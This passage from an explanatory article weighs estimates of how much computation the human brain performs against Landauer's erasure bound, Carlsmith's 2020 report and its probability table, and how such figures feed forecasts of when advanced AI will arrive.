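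Landauer's principle therefore rules out 10^27 ordinary irreversible operations per second, but it does not rule out reversible ones. Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that microtubules perform quantum computation, which is reversible until the result is measured. A defender of their theory could accept the bound and reply that it does not apply, but would then have to explain how a warm, wet cell protects such delicate operations. Kaplan noted that existing quantum computers are rudimentary and hard to run for long without destroying information.

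The estimate from single neurons is a harder case because it falls below the bound. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, mentions a deep neural network that David Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needs about 10^10 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, and at that rate the bound allows at most 6.7 erasures per operation.

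Whether the brain could do this much computing depends on how many bits it erases per operation. At one bit, it would need 3 watts. At eight, it would need 24 watts, slightly more than it has. At 512, the number a standard digital multiplier erases, it would need about 1,500 watts. The bound therefore rules out a brain that does the network's arithmetic the way an ordinary chip does, but it can't rule out the estimate. The estimate does exceed the ATP cap, as does Thagard's figure of the same size.

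Carlsmith gives the estimate little weight for a different reason, which is that the network predicts a neuron's voltage and spike timing very precisely, and a smaller network might be enough for the brain's tasks. Work on the retina suggests how large the difference could be. Networks that predict when the retina's output cells fire imply 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, while Moravec estimated only 10^9 calculations per second for detecting edges and motion. Moravec's figure leaves out other things the retina does, such as anticipating motion, but the size of the gap still surprised Carlsmith.

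### Carlsmith's conclusions and their use in forecasts

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He also gave probabilities for the minimum FLOP/s needed in a narrower case, where the model has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain.

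| FLOP/s needed for such a model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 10^13 | 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% |
| More than 10^21 | 5% |

Carlsmith's median estimate is around 10^15 FLOP/s. It comes mainly from counting spikes at synapses and allowing some FLOPs for each, with more for learning and for working out whether each neuron fires. Physical limits matter only at the top of the range. His low probability for figures above 10^21 rests on his view that the brain's parts waste energy, the confidence of the experts he spoke to, and the lower results of other methods. He warned that these experts were not a representative sample and that the way he found them may have favoured people who expect low figures.

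Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy, drew on his analysis in 2020 to forecast when training different kinds of AI system would become feasible. Such forecasts are sensitive to the FLOP/s figure used for the brain. For example, 30 years is about 10^9 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s a brain would do the equivalent of 10^24 FLOPs by the age of 30. Using the erasure bound instead would raise the total to nearly 7 × 10^30. A forecaster who treated the bound as an estimate rather than a ceiling could predict the arrival of advanced AI much too late.

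A single H100 chip already performs about as many FLOP/s as Carlsmith's best guess for matching the brain. Someone would also have to create the software and provide enough memory. Storing five bits for each of 10^14 synapses would take about 60 terabytes, far more than one H100 holds.

Some forecasters now rely mainly on the observed effects of existing AI systems. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) concludes that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Such an estimate does not require a figure for the brain's computing power.
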